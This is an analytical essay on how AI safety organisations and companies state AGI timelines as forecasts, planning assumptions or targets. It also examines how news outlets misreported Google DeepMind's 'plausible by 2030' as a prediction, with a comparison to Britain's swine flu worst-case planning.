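Stating the probability next to the plan is an easy remedy. In the discussion under his essay, Ord suggested telling people that leading forecasters can't rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably arrive before 2040. This gives listeners a reason to prepare now and no grounds for complaint if it hasn't arrived by 2030. Silence is risky too, since an organisation that called early AGI implausible would lose the most credibility if it arrived.

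### Does work on short timelines do any harm?

The reader who gave even odds on five years also argued that work aimed at short timelines does little damage and mostly stays useful if timelines turn out long, whereas work aimed at long timelines is less useful if AGI comes soon. This is plausible for most technical research, since the researchers can move on to later systems.

Another reader replied with AI companies as a counterexample, writing that Anthropic and others seem to reason that powerful AI could come soon, that they should therefore be at the forefront to make it safe, and that this justifies pushing the forefront forward. If this kind of racing speeds up AI, it makes an early date more likely and leaves everyone less time to prepare. It can therefore do harm on every timeline, unlike spending money on a precaution that nobody ends up needing.

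A third reader doubted that assuming short timelines makes any difference, arguing that AI companies exist to build AGI and can't choose to do it slowly, so they would race whatever their staff believed about dates. That may be true of a company already competing for customers and investors, but another reply pointed out that people still decide whether to join or fund it. Someone who takes a job at an AI company because "it's coming anyway, and soon" is acting on the assumption of short timelines.

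A short timeline alone doesn't justify racing. A company also needs to show that its being in front makes AI safer and that its rivals won't speed up in response. But a short timeline makes the alternatives look hopeless, because treaties take years. Ord told Wiblin that a race to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and use it to dominate a rival isn't strategically viable. He thinks an agreement between the United States and China will become more plausible as people see more capable systems and the danger stops being abstract. He also thinks people dismiss the problem of checking compliance after very little thought. In the Cold War, he recalled, the United States and the Soviet Union found that they could saw bombers in half and leave the pieces on the runway for the other side's spy planes to see. It took them a long time to think of that, and a planner certain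 of AGI next year has no reason to start looking for an equivalent.

The reader's claim therefore holds for most safety research, but not for building more powerful AI in the name of safety.

### Which preparations depend on the date?

A preparation passes the threshold rule on almost any timeline if it takes few resources or keeps most of its value when AGI comes late. The table gives rough judgments of how the cases above and a few others fare on this test.

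| Preparation | If AGI comes late | Does it depend on the date? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent testing, technical staff in government, tracking of AI's abilities and economic effects | Still useful | Hardly |
| Safety research on current systems | Staff and some methods carry over | A little; detailed plans for using today's techniques are worth most if AGI comes soon |
| Ordinary security improvements at AI companies | Still useful | Hardly |
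| Extreme security | Slows work and may provoke a backlash | Yes, unless slower progress is welcome |
| Compulsory testing before release | Adds cost and friction | Yes, with the same exception |
| Books, new research fields, outreach to students | Worth most | Yes; they lose value if AGI comes first |
| Giving up a PhD or other slow project to work on AI now | The years are lost | Yes |
| Speeding up AI in order to lead on safety | The danger arrives sooner | Needs more than an early date to justify it |

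Sarma and colleagues make a similar division. They add forums for international coordination to the measures worth having on any timeline, and say that aggressive near-term safety requirements make sense only if transformative AI is close. They also advise that security policy should assume an early date. The two positions are consistent if a government builds the capacity to test AI systems now and imposes stricter rules once it finds a dangerous ability. This plan doesn't depend on wide agreement about when transformative AI will arrive, provided that the tests find the ability in time.

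Preparations that depend on when AGI arrives need a probability to justify them. A director who asks her staff to abandon five-year projects, or asks a legislature for rules that make sense only if AGI is near, has to say how likely she thinks an early date is, because she can't argue that little would be lost by preparing too early.

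## What do safety organisations say they assume, and what do they say they expect?

Few organisations that prepare for early AI publish the probability behind their plans. Open Philanthropy, the funder that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025, published one in 2016, shortly before making AI risk a major priority. Others have mostly used words like "plausible" and "could" instead of giving a probability.

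### Open Philanthropy's one in ten

Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy at the time, put the chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years at 10% or more in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016). He defined transformative AI, roughly, as AI that sets off a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He called the 10% moderately robust, but was highly confident only that the most thorough investigation possible would arrive at 1% or more.

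The 10% forecast is a minimum. Someone who thought transformative AI had a 10% chance of arriving by 2036 could have agreed with it, and so could someone who thought its arrival by then was nearly certain.

Karnofsky first looked at surveys of AI researchers. The one he found most useful covered a kind of AI that he considered mostly more demanding than his own definition. The median answer gave it a 10% chance of arriving by 2024, and the mean answer put that date at 2034. He put little weight on surveys because he thought people answered them off the cuff and that participants might be unusually enthusiastic about AI. He relied more on long conversations with three friends who were young researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. They had been listing the core problems that AI still had to solve, and none clearly needed decades of trial and error. Karnofsky admitted that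 three friends were not a representative sample. Amodei and Olah later co-founded Anthropic.

Karnofsky concluded that it was "appropriate to act as though" the chance of transformative AI by 2036 was at least 10%. This is a planning assumption about a probability, so his staff did not have to assume that transformative AI would arrive by then. Bratman's builder budgets for the highest price while expecting a lower one, whereas Karnofsky planned on the same probability he believed.

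He also wrote that without this estimate, AI would probably still have been one of the organisation's focus areas, but he would not have ranked it so high. He did not think large stakes were enough on their own. He had earlier argued against reasoning that resembles "Pascal's mugging", in which a large enough payoff justifies acting on an arbitrarily small probability, and he now added that being unable to prove a probability low does not make it reasonably high. If his advisers had given him a longer and more varied list of unsolved problems, he wrote, his estimate could have been much lower than 10%. For comparison, he gave a chance of 5% or less to meat grown from stem cells competing with ordinary meat within 20 years. In a companion post, Open Philanthropy called the decision "a risk worth taking" and said it was not confident about how the future would go.

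Ten years later, the organisation writes about timelines more often but gives fewer numbers. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger, who had spent most of his time there on global health, admitted that people with short timelines had predicted recent progress much more accurately than he had. He had begun each of the last few years half expecting progress to slow, but continued fast progress now looked to him like "the default path", though he noted that such extrapolation can also drive bubbles. His plan was more cautious than his belief, with Coefficient Giving spreading its bets across many possible futures and his colleague Claire Zabel building a team to prepare in case "we do find ourselves in short timelines worlds".

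That spring, Coefficient Giving told job applicants that there were "quite plausibly only a few years" left to do the work. In a later post, *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Emily Oehlsen, who heads that work, wrote that her own timelines had shortened, citing the progress of coding agents, the leading AI companies' revenue and her own daily use of AI. She was uncertain about all this and thought most of the organisation's work was worth doing even if timelines turned out to be long. Zabel's team was "planning for short timelines specifically", while the other AI teams hedged across different dates.

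Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety and related work in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on course to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. This rise may not be due only to a change in its forecast. Oehlsen gave another reason for hurrying, which is that she expects a wave of new donors, and organisations need time to hire and grow before they can spend large sums well. Coefficient Giving is also greatly increasing its giving to global health and farm animal welfare this year, where AI timelines matter much less.

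Its grantmakers say they changed some of their plans because their timelines shortened. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, they wrote that "as our AI timelines shorten" they had put more effort into gaps for which nobody had sent a good application, and had closed an open call for proposals to make time for this. Readers could use Karnofsky's number to judge whether his plan made sense given his own beliefs. The newer statements show that the organisation's timelines have shortened, but not by how much.

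### What "plausible" covers

Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. In January 2025, writing for himself and not for Apollo, he asked what the plan was if AI came soon. He called it "plausible" that by 2027 an AI could replace a top researcher at a leading AI company with no loss of ability, and he wanted the companies to publish detailed plans for that case. He thought even readers who doubted this should give it a chance of more than about 10%, and that this was enough to need a plan.

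This is the threshold argument. Hobbhahn himself did not think 2027 unlikely, though the argument could easily give that impression. In the same post, he called these dates "my median timelines" and said that such an AI might even exist by the end of 2025. He gave his scenario about even odds but asked readers to accept only a one-in-ten chance, since the argument needed no more.

In his plan, Hobbhahn also assumed that nobody would make a major breakthrough in AI safety techniques and that companies would accept a delay of no more than three months. These assumptions were deliberately pessimistic, like the heavy traffic that Mosterín's engineer assumes when designing a bridge. One reader pointed out that Hobbhahn had also assumed governments would not react in time, which left out most of the work that might persuade them to act. Another objected to his claim that any plan without certain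 measures would very likely end in catastrophe, arguing that things might go well without some of them, even if only by luck. Hobbhahn conceded the point and said he had meant that leaving the measures out would carry more risk than he was willing to take. His original claim had presented this judgment about acceptable risk as a forecast of disaster, although the post was otherwise careful to distinguish the two.

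80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on how to do good with their careers, announced in *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) that it would put its new effort into AGI and do little or no research on careers in other fields. In the original March text, it based this decision on AGI by 2030 being "plausible", though "far from guaranteed", and accepted that it was "taking a bet". It had ranked AI as its most pressing problem since 2016, so the early date was a reason to concentrate its effort on AI, but not its only reason for working on it.

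The threshold rule sets a high bar for a change this expensive, but 80,000 Hours gave no number. As evidence that the date was plausible, it cited the combined forecast on the prediction website Metaculus, an analysis by the research group Epoch of what might limit AI's growth, the opinions of people inside AI companies, and a review of the arguments by Convergence Analysis.

A commenter on the announcement objected to the Metaculus forecast. He wrote that the question had "AGI" in its title, but an AI could meet its conditions by passing a few tests of coding and general knowledge, assembling a complicated model car and imitating a person in conversation. The conditions did not require it to carry out a task over days or weeks, or to learn new skills as fast as people do, so an AI could meet them and still be unable to replace an office worker.

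One of the people behind the announcement agreed that the question was a mediocre proxy, which 80,000 Hours had included mainly to show how far forecasts had moved in a few years. The same person then posted two footnotes that the charity had cut to save space. One defined AGI, as the charity used the term internally, as AI that performs at least as well as half of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. In the other, the charity acknowledged that the Metaculus question did not match this definition, because it required robotics, which made it harder, but did not require long-term planning, which made it easier. The published announcement therefore gave a date for AGI without defining the term, alongside a forecast that used a different definition.

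80,000 Hours has since changed the date. Until January 2026 the page on its own website referred to AGI by 2030, and it now refers to AGI "within the next decade". A footnote explains that the charity now thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than by 2030, and that neither period has a majority of its credence. This forecast is loose enough to fit someone who gave 25% to the years before 2030, 35% to the next five and 40% to everything later, or someone who gave 40%, 45% and 15%. The charity therefore puts the chance of AGI by 2030 below one half, and it still follows the strategy it adopted when the page gave that date.

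*Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* started from a forecast and did something similar. It gave a median of 2027 for AGI and advised people who shared that forecast to, for example, skip intermediate career steps and discount projects that pay off late. In February 2026 the writer moved the median to the end of 2029 and said that the recommendations still held. This makes some sense because the new median was a little under four years away, and the old one had been three years away when the essay appeared.

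Forecasts at 80,000 Hours changed again during the year, at least for one staff member. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin recalled that in January he would have been "pretty shocked" to see AI research fully automated in 2027, but had thought it imaginable in 2028 and plausible by 2029 or 2030. By July he thought it imaginable in 2027 and plausible in 2028, though he still saw a very real chance that it would take until the mid-2030s. His forecast does not conflict with the one in his employer's footnote, which is about AGI rather than the full automation of AI research.

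Readers cannot tell what probability "plausible" stands for unless the writer gives one. Hobbhahn used it for something he gave even odds, while asking others to give it 10%. 80,000 Hours now uses it for something it thinks less likely than not, and Wiblin places it one step above "imaginable". Google DeepMind has also called powerful AI by 2030 plausible. This vagueness matters little in an argument that needs only a modest probability, but outsiders can learn almost nothing from the word about what the speaker expects.

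80,000 Hours added to the confusion by suggesting that people thinking about a similar change consider whether how they act "lines up with" their "best-guess timelines". A planner who hedges would fail that check even if she followed the threshold rule exactly.

### Anthropic's could, will and expect

Anthropic's leaders have made much stronger claims than "plausible". In January 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things was "most likely to happen in 2026-2027". A month later he wrote that AI comparable to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" would arrive "possibly by 2026 or 2027" and "almost certainly no later than 2030". Ord quotes both passages in a Forethought essay and treats the later one as a clarification.

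The two statements can be consistent. If Amodei gave 40% to 2026 and 2027 together, and less to any other pair of years, those two years would be both his most likely window and merely possible. But someone who read only the January statement would probably think he put the chance above one half, unlike someone who read only the February one. The clearest part is his claim about 2030, a bold forecast that leaves almost no probability beyond the end of the decade, whereas Ord's 80% interval runs to the 2120s.

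In March the company used wording of three different strengths about what it calls "powerful AI". It defines this as AI that, among other things, matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can work on its own for days or weeks. Two of the wordings are in its submission to the White House, which had asked for advice on a national AI plan, and the third is in the blog post announcing the submission.

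- Anthropic (2025) told the government that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027".
- In the introduction to the same submission, it wrote that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029.
- In the blog post, Anthropic wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027".

"Could emerge as soon as" gives the earliest date the company took seriously, much like the 10% point on a probability curve, while "we expect" gives the date it thought most likely, or at least more likely than not. The blog post also left out most of 2027, which shortened the window from more than a year to about six months. The weekly newsletter Transformer included the firmer "we expect" sentence in its highlights of Anthropic's comments to the government, in *What AI companies want from Trump*.

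In the blog post, Anthropic credited its expectation to Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei was more careful in the essay, writing that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. He then assumed for the rest of the essay that it would come reasonably soon, so Anthropic was citing an essay built on a planning assumption as the source of a forecast.

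It's unclear which wording was closest to the company's real view, since Amodei's January statement supports "expect" and his February one supports "could". This hardly affects the classification, because telling a government that something "will be built" within four years is a forecast. Anthropic attached no probability to any of the three sentences, but some of its requests depended on the date. Its request for 50 gigawatts of new power for the AI industry by 2027 makes most sense if the early date is right. It also asked the government to build its own capacity to test AI models, which would cost much less and be useful whenever powerful AI came.

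Anthropic has since tied its own obligations to a forecast. Its safety policy contains a threshold for AI that accelerates AI progress, which is met if the company either observes such a speed-up or expects one. In an amended securities filing in November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed in its current models. METR had published its estimate that the pace had doubled a few days earlier.

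A rule like this is a sensible form of hedging, but outsiders can't tell from it how confident Anthropic is. Anthropic might have declared the threshold met because it thinks a large acceleration is nearly certain, or because declaring it early does less harm than declaring it late. A stated probability would have made the reason clear.

### OpenAI's goals

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the company's goals of having an automated AI "research intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He added that OpenAI "may totally fail at this goal" and said he was publishing them because the public had an interest in knowing.

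OpenAI's two dates are targets. A company rarely sets a target it thinks is impossible, so they show that OpenAI's leaders thought both dates had some real chance of being met. But to make people work faster, a manager may set a date she expects to miss.

September 2026 has passed, and it is unclear whether OpenAI met the first goal, because Altman's announcement gave no test for what counts as an intern. According to Wiblin, by July the best models were often completing well-specified programming tasks that take a human professional 12 to 24 hours. That is close to enough if an intern is someone who can take over a day's programming. But Wiblin also found that the models did far worse at messy, open-ended work, and he stressed that programming is only part of AI research. The goal was much harder if an intern has to choose which experiment to run and notice when the result makes no sense.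 The same problem will arise with the second goal in March 2028 unless OpenAI says beforehand what an automated researcher must be able to do.

### Who moves between assuming and expecting

None of these organisations states only an assumption. Coefficient Giving's short-timelines team comes closest, since it prepares for a case that may not arise, but the funder's leaders also say they now find that case more likely. Anthropic states expectations, and Karnofsky stated a modest one. Hobbhahn gave a forecast and argued from an assumption in the same post. 80,000 Hours began with a possibility and later published a rough forecast that put the probability of AGI by 2030 below one half.

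Anthropic's blog post strengthened "could" to "expect", whereas Hobbhahn asked readers to accept only a 10% chance of short timelines, though he put it at about 50%. He had a good reason to, since fewer people will dispute a weaker claim. Anyone who wants others to prepare does better to rest the case on the weakest claim that supports preparing. A critic who suspects that an organisation's "planning assumption" is really a belief may therefore be right about that organisation, and can find out by asking for its probability.

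| Who and when | Words that carry the claim | Kind of statement | Probability given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, May 2016 | "act as though there is at least a 10% chance" | Forecast, also used as the planning assumption | At least 10% by 2036 |
| Coefficient Giving, March 2026 | "if we do find ourselves in short timelines worlds" | Planning assumption | None |
| Coefficient Giving, later in 2026 | "planning for short timelines specifically" | Planning assumption for one team; the writer's own forecast has shortened | None |
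| Hobbhahn, January 2025 | "plausible"; "my median timelines" | Planning assumption for readers, forecast for himself | About 50% by 2027; asks readers for more than 10% |
| 80,000 Hours, March 2025 | "plausible"; "taking a bet" | Planning assumption resting on a loose forecast | None |
| 80,000 Hours, since early 2026 | "within the next decade" | Forecast | Below 50% by 2030, and lower than for 2030–2035 |
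| Amodei, January 2025 | "most likely to happen in 2026-2027" | Forecast | None |
| Amodei, February 2025 | "possibly by 2026 or 2027" | Forecast | "Almost certainly" by 2030 |
| Anthropic, submission, March 2025 | "could emerge as soon as"; "will be built" | Forecast, in two strengths | None |
| Anthropic, blog post, March 2025 | "we expect" | Forecast | None |
| Anthropic, securities filing, November 2026 | "what we expect from future models" | Forecast that triggers a company rule | None |
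| Altman for OpenAI, October 2025 | "may totally fail at this goal" | Target | None |

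## How often is a planning assumption reported as a forecast?

Nobody appears to have counted. Many content analyses sort AI news articles by subject or tone, but none seems to measure whether reporters pass on a date for advanced AI in the sense its source intended. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, covers several such analyses, including one of 30 years of *New York Times* articles and one of Chinese state-aligned media. They track how hopeful or worried the coverage is and which risks it mentions. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) also describes the field as mostly mapping themes and sentiment. *The Many Morals of AI* (October 2026) compares AI news across countries and finds a cautionary bias in North America. Tone doesn't show whether an article is accurate, since a gloomy article can still get the date right.

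Without a count, the best evidence comes from single cases. The clearest is a paper Google DeepMind published in April 2025.

### What Google DeepMind wrote

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out how Google DeepMind means to prevent AGI from doing severe harm. They list the assumptions behind their choices. On timelines, they are "highly uncertain" about when powerful AI will arrive but find it "plausible" that developers will build it by 2030.

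Because there may be very little time, they want safety measures that the company could put in place quickly whenever it needed them, which they call an "anytime" approach. They therefore concentrate on measures that fit the way companies already train AI models. They leave slower foundational research out of the paper because it could take many years, but they recommend investing in it too, since it might make AI safer in the end. They also say they prepare for severe risks "even before they start to appear likely", as a planner following the threshold rule would.

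In their section on timelines, Shah and colleagues make what they call the "uncertain timelines assumption". They assume that nobody knows when AGI will arrive, so many dates are plausible, including early ones. They define "Exceptional AGI" as AI at least as good as the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, and "short timelines" as its arrival before the end of the decade.

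The forecasts Shah and colleagues cite in support are mostly much later than 2030, though each is for a slightly different milestone. In 2022 the researcher Ajeya Cotra gave transformative AI a 15% chance of arriving by 2030 and even odds by 2040. A 2023 survey of AI researchers found even odds of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. The strongest support for an early date is a Metaculus forecast, which in October 2024 gave an 80% chance that by 2029 an AI would pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which it has to pass for human in two-hour interviews. Shah and colleagues also recall how badly people have predicted technology before, and they advise caution about putting much probability on any one path. In 1960, for example, the Nobel laureate Herbert Simon expected machines to be able to do any human work within 20 years.

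The year 2030 also appears in the paper as the end of a planning period, which has little to do with when AGI will arrive. The paper's assessment of whether computing power, data and algorithms can keep improving covers only five years, partly because the authors can't make well-informed estimates beyond that and partly because longer plans are hard to make in a field that changes so fast. A reader who keeps seeing the year could easily mistake it for the expected date of AGI.

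As at 80,000 Hours, "plausible" here doesn't mean that the authors think AGI will probably arrive by 2030.

### How the press reported it

Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025) wrote in the company's announcement, *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, that AGI "could be here within the coming years". They mentioned neither 2030 nor their uncertainty, so a reporter who wanted a date had to find it in the paper.

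Some news articles reported the planning assumption well. Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* put the plan in its headline and reported in the text that AGI "could plausibly arrive by 2030" and that the date is hard to predict. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind says AGI might outthink humans by 2030* described 2030 as a possible date with significant uncertainty. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind outlines safety framework for future AGI development* (2025) covered the safety measures without giving the paper's date for AGI.

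Other headlines were stronger than the articles beneath them. Nolan's article for *Fortune* was titled *Google DeepMind 145-page paper predicts AGI will match human skills by 2030*, but she wrote in her first sentence that human-level AI "could plausibly arrive by 2030". Further down, under a subheading about uncertain timelines, she quoted both "highly uncertain" and "plausible". Anyone who read only the headline would have learned of a prediction that the paper doesn't contain. Clark (2025) wrote in the title of *Import AI 407* that "DeepMind sees AGI by 2030", but in the text he called this "a possibility" and listed it among the company's assumptions.

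Several outlets kept the word "could" but added a verb of prediction. Ars Technica, as quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind Details All the Ways AGI Could Wreck the World*, wrote of AGI that the researchers "project that it could happen by 2030". A Slashdot commenter complained that "all they really do is predict that AGI will be real soon", with no sane reason for it. One comment proves little, but it shows that readers can take a statement as a forecast even when it says "could".

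The most alarming version appeared in Indian outlets, such as NDTV's *AI Could Achieve Human-Like Intelligence By 2030 And 'Destroy Mankind', Google Predicts*. The phrase "permanently destroy humanity" comes from the paper, where Shah and colleagues use it to explain what counts as severe harm. Risks of that kind clearly count, while a self-driving car crash, at the other end of their scale, doesn't. They also expect that AGI could pose a risk of severe harm. Nolan put the phrase in the same sentence as the date, and NDTV followed her wording closely enough elsewhere that its writer probably worked from her article. Madhyamam's *Human-like intelligence by 2030* went further and reported a prediction that AI could destroy humanity by 2030, the date that had been given for AGI's arrival.

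Two more Indian reports stated the date more cautiously. Karim, in *AI could permanently destroy humanity, predicts Google*, wrote for Odisha TV that AGI "could emerge as early as 2030", and NewsX wrote "possibly as early as 2030". Both made a small mistake in the other direction by making 2030 the earliest date, since powerful AI "by 2030" could arrive in 2027.

The Ukrainian technology site ITC.ua (2025) ended its report by urging people to talk about AGI now if the researchers are right "and AGI will change the world in just five years", although the researchers had not written that it would.

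### Did the researchers "anticipate" AGI this decade?

AiNews' *Google DeepMind Predicts AGI by 2030, Details Safety Plans in 145-Page Report* quotes the line "We anticipate the development of an Exceptional AGI" from the paper and reports that the paper places this within the decade. This looks like decisive evidence that the paper does make a prediction.

Everything after "We anticipate" in that sentence appears word for word in the paper's section on timelines, where it completes the definition of "short timelines". Someone seems to have replaced the opening of the definition with "We anticipate", turning a definition into a forecast. The altered sentence would contradict the rest of the section, which assumes that the timeline is uncertain.

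It is unclear who first printed the sentence in this form. The AiNews article includes a criticism from Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who had made the same point to the news site TechCrunch, according to Nolan. The writer therefore seems to have drawn on other coverage, and may have found the quotation there. The writer also states in a note that ChatGPT helped with the writing. The altered words could have come from the other coverage, from ChatGPT, or from a paraphrase mistakenly put in quotation marks. The same article calls Exceptional AGI "plausible by 2030", so it contains both the accurate version and the altered one.

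An invented quotation does more damage than a loose headline because readers who check only press coverage won't catch it. A reader who doubted the headline would find the researchers apparently confirming it in their own words.

### A rough tally

The table sorts the twelve outlets by how they treated the date. "Accurate" means an outlet presented 2030 as a possibility and said the date was uncertain. "Hedged" means it kept a word such as "could" but left out the uncertainty or added a verb of prediction. "Converted" means it somewhere presented AGI by 2030 as what Google expects.

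| Outlet | Wording about the date | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Axios | "could plausibly arrive by 2030" | Accurate |
| The Decoder | "might outthink humans by 2030" | Accurate |
| Karim, for Odisha TV | "could emerge as early as 2030" | Hedged |
| NewsX | "possibly as early as 2030" | Hedged |
| Ars Technica, quoted on Slashdot | "project that it could happen by 2030" | Hedged |
| NDTV | "could", with "Google Predicts" | Hedged |
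| Madhyamam | "predicted" that AI "could" destroy humanity by 2030 | Hedged, with the date on the wrong event |
| Nolan, for *Fortune* | Headline "predicts"; text "could plausibly" | Converted in the headline, accurate in the text |
| Clark | Title "sees AGI by 2030"; text "a possibility" | Converted in the title, accurate in the text |
| AiNews | "forecasts the arrival of AGI by 2030" | Converted |
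| ITC.ua | "AGI will change the world in just five years" | Converted |
| SiliconANGLE | None | No date |

Of the eleven outlets that gave a date, four reported it as a forecast at least once. The number rises to seven if we include the phrase "predicts that AI could", which many readers would probably take as a forecast.

This convenience sample of reports that were easy to find online can't show how often planning assumptions are reported as forecasts. Dramatic headlines are easier to find than dull ones, which would push the share up. Some of the reports also copied others, so one editor's choice may be counted several times. Even in a random sample of eleven independent reports, four such cases would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 65%.

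### What Shane Legg expected

The headlines were wrong about the paper, but they were close to the view of one of its 30 authors, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist. Nolan reported that Legg has said for decades that his median forecast for AGI is 2028. In 2011 he gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, if no catastrophe halted progress.

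Legg has since become more confident. He told the mathematician Hannah Fry in an interview that there was a 50% chance of "minimal AGI", an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, by 2028 (The Decoder, *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*). On November 25, 2026, according to Digg, he said the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 was over 50% and provisionally estimated it at 65%.

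When the paper came out in April 2025, a journalist could have accurately written that Legg, one of its authors, gave AGI even odds of arriving by 2028. The paper's date would still not have been a prediction. Legg told Fry that "full" AGI, which covers the whole range of human thinking, including new scientific theories, would follow three to six years after minimal AGI. If minimal AGI arrived in 2028, full AGI would arrive between 2031 and 2034. Exceptional AGI seems to fall between the two, so if Legg already held these views in April 2025, he may not have expected exceptional AGI by 2030.

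Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, who was not an author, had told NBC News a month earlier that AGI would probably arrive in five to ten years. Nolan noted that this put 2030 at the early end of his range. The paper had 30 authors, and "plausible" may have been the strongest claim they could all agree on.

Reporters who wrote "predicts" thus misdescribed the document, though someone at DeepMind did hold the belief they reported. A critic who suspected that the planning assumption reflected a real expectation would have been at least partly right about Legg, and about Hobbhahn at Apollo Research. Measuring how often the press misleads people about what AI researchers believe requires checking the researchers' own probabilities as well as the documents.

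People also misreport forecasts that include probabilities. AGIRecord, an anonymous website that scores people's AI predictions, lists 2018 as Legg's "predicted arrival" for human-level AI and marks him wrong. The entry also includes the remark that he "gave a distribution rather than a single date". He had given human-level AI a 90% chance of not arriving by 2018, so he didn't expect it by then.

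### Britain's 65,000 swine flu deaths

Public health officials have dealt with this problem for longer than AI researchers have, and in at least one case the outcome is known. In July 2009, during the swine flu pandemic, British planners published a worst-case figure of 65,000 deaths, and the actual toll was 457.

The Independent's *Swine flu outbreak cost UK £1.2bn* reported a year later that warnings of 65,000 deaths in a worst case had "proved far too pessimistic". This treats a worst case as a forecast. A worst case is too pessimistic only if nothing that bad could realistically have happened, and a mild outcome alone can't show that. According to StrategicRISK's *An official inquiry finds that the UK was well prepared*, critics accused the government of overreacting and raising public fears about a disease that killed fewer people than an average seasonal flu.

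The government had commissioned Dame Deirdre Hine, a doctor, to review its response. Williams (2010) reported in *Public Finance* that she judged it "proportionate and effective". The response cost the public sector £1.2 billion, of which about £655 million went on vaccine contracts, antiviral drugs, facemasks and other preparations for a flu epidemic. The mild outcome doesn't refute her verdict, just as a hurricane missing a city doesn't show that evacuating it was a mistake.

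Most of the 65,000 figure's critics were probably unaware that it was far below the worst case in the government's standing plan. Hine (2010), in *The 2009 influenza pandemic*, gives that as 750,000 additional deaths. A planning text that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published shows where such a number comes from. Up to 50% of the population might fall ill, and up to 2.5% of those might die. In a country of about 60 million people,

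60,000,000 × 0.50 × 0.025 = 750,000

Multiplying the two upper limits gives a result much less likely than either limit alone. The planners acknowledge that combining the figures "can be misleading" and that high rates of both illness and death are "relatively unlikely" together. They still recommend basing national planning on 750,000 deaths. In the swine flu pandemic, about 800,000 people fell ill and 457 died, or roughly 1 in 1,750, compared with 1 in 40 in the planning text.

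Hine declined to recommend a worst-case figure and asked the Government Chief Scientific Adviser to convene a working group on how officials calculate planning scenarios. She left ministers to decide whether to pay for the full worst case. Her 28 recommendations also aimed to improve how officials develop scientific advice and how the government communicates with the public. UK Parliament's *Committee publishes report on scientific advice and evidence in emergencies* (2011) records that in March 2011 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee criticised the adviser's detachment from the National Risk Assessment, the government's list of possible emergencies. The government writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for every risk on that list.

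When MPs debated the committee's findings that September, one speaker explained that a reasonable worst case is "a prediction of the worst that might realistically happen", not of the actual outcome (Parallel Parliament, *Scientific Advice (Emergencies) Debate*, 2011). The speaker was not surprised that this was hard to convey to the public and the media. Part of the difficulty is that the speaker, while trying to separate a planning figure from a prediction, still called it a prediction.

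The flu planners labelled their figure a "worst case", while DeepMind's date had no such label, but critics still judged the flu figure as a failed forecast. "Worst case" describes the kind of number but not its likelihood, and readers who aren't given a probability tend to assume one. "Relatively unlikely" is more informative, and a percentage would be more informative still, although a planner without a good estimate may reasonably be reluctant to invent one.

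### How the wording changes

In the DeepMind coverage, small edits changed the meaning of a sentence, though most were minor on their own. The simplest was dropping a qualifier. "We find it plausible" became "sees" in the title of Clark's newsletter, though his text kept the qualifier. Headlines are short, so a word that only weakens the claim is an obvious one to cut.

Writers also change the verb, and "predicts" is more striking than "considers possible". Editors rather than reporters usually write headlines, which may explain why Nolan's article and its headline disagree. When an organisation calls an outcome plausible, "says" would be accurate and as short as "predicts".

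Some reports also reduce a range of years to a single year. Rodman (2025) repeated the Ars Technica subheading that AGI "could arrive in 2030". The paper's wording was "by 2030", which also includes earlier years.

In the most serious errors, writers took words from a definition and used them as a claim about the future, as with "We anticipate" and "permanently destroy humanity". Other writers then copied the altered versions, because they couldn't tell from another article that a qualifier was missing. The announcement had made this more likely by leaving out the authors' uncertainty.

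Reports can also understate a forecast. In the same newsletter, Clark wrote that his own company, Anthropic, "thinks things could happen" by late 2026 or early 2027, although the company had written "we expect" in a blog post a month earlier. A researcher who looked only for overstated claims would miss cases like this and overestimate the bias.

### How to count properly

A proper study would start from the original documents, because a search that starts from news stories finds the striking ones first. A researcher would list every public document from, say, 2023 to 2026 in which an AI company, safety group or funder gives a date for advanced AI. Before looking at any coverage, she would classify each statement as a forecast, a planning assumption, a target or an illustrative scenario, taking particular care with documents such as *AI 2027*, whose title includes a year. She would then use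 a news database to collect every report that mentions one of the documents within a month of its publication, and group the reports that copy one another.

Coders would judge which of the four kinds of statement each passage about the date describes, without knowing which document it came from. They would code the headline, the opening and the rest of the article separately, because many people read only the headline. At least two people would code every passage, so that the researcher could measure how often they disagree. She would also need to decide in advance how to code phrases like "predicts that AI could", since that decision alone moved the rough tally from four to seven.

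A study of this question should report the share of reports on dated planning assumptions that present the date as a forecast. It should also report the share of forecasts that reporters presented as mere possibilities. If the two shares were similar, careless reading would be a better explanation for the errors than a preference for predictions.

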